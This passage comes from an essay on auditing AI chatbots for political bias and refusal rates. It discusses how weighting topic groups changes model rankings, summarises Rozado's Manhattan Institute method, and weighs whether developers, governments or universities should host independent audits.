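Ash has the lowest refusal rate in every group, so it refuses least under all four weightings and would under any other weighting of these groups. The order of Birch and Cedar depends on the weights. If the two domestic groups share the remaining weight equally, Birch refuses less than Cedar until foreign governments carry about 21% of the total, where the order reverses. People who disagree about these two models can then discuss whether foreign governments deserve more than about a fifth of the weight instead of arguing about the auditor's motives.

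Auditors should choose the weightings before testing, because Birch's refusal rate could be anywhere from 4% to 40% depending on the weights. Averages for groups of topics can also hide reversals on single topics. For example, Ash might refuse more often than Cedar only on Thailand. No weighting can show how a model behaves on a topic that nobody tested.

Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute shows how this could work. To measure political lean, he compared models' wording with speeches in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, scored their sentiment towards public figures, and gave them political questionnaires. He then averaged the four standardised results with equal weight to rank 20 models. Google made both the least biased model, Gemma 1.1 2b, and the most biased, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

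Rozado acknowledges that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking. The direction of the bias is more robust, because the chatbots leaned left on average by all four methods, so reweighting the four would not reverse it. The models are now old, but separating the direction from the ranking in this way could still be useful in audits of current models.

### Who should host audits

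Unlike outside auditors, developers can see what people ask their models, so they can weight a reference set by real use. They can also test a model before its release. But few critics will accept a company's verdict on its own product. Audits would be more credible if developers published how often users raise each topic and their exact system prompts, and let others do the scoring.

A government can pay for an audit year after year and may be able to require access to models. But it can also punish companies, and its topic list may change after an election. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal already damages the agency's credibility as an independent body by aligning it with a political agenda. Governments are better suited to fund an audit, or to use its results when buying AI systems, than to write its questions.

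Academics usually explain their methods in detail, but they are slow. The models in Waight and colleagues' main results, for example, were already off the market. Journals also reward new ideas more than repeats of the same audit. Universities are therefore better suited to developing methods and checking other people's audits than to running the same test every month.

In a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado concludes that there is an "urgent need for independent platforms" to monitor and document political bias in AI systems. A permanent platform could maintain the topic pool, draw a new sample for each model, and keep the answers after the developer withdraws the model. The platform could also correct for strict or lenient human judges with a statistical model of raters like V-Dem's. The institute has its own politics, but the proposal does not depend on them.

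Groups with very different politics also seem to prefer outside scrutiny to enforcement by the FTC. Purnell and Thierer argue that users can learn about bias from public research, and cite the Washington Post's audit as an example. Free Press would rather open AI platforms to independent researchers. The two may not agree on which topics to test, though, since Free Press wants researchers to look for discrimination against legally protected groups, while the Post asked about partisan issues. An independent testing platform could cover both and report the results separately.

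An audit platform would need several funders with different politics, so that losing one would not end the audit. It would also need competitors. If every developer, journalist and government relied on one platform, a slant in its topic pool would affect all of them, and developers would have only one test to train for.
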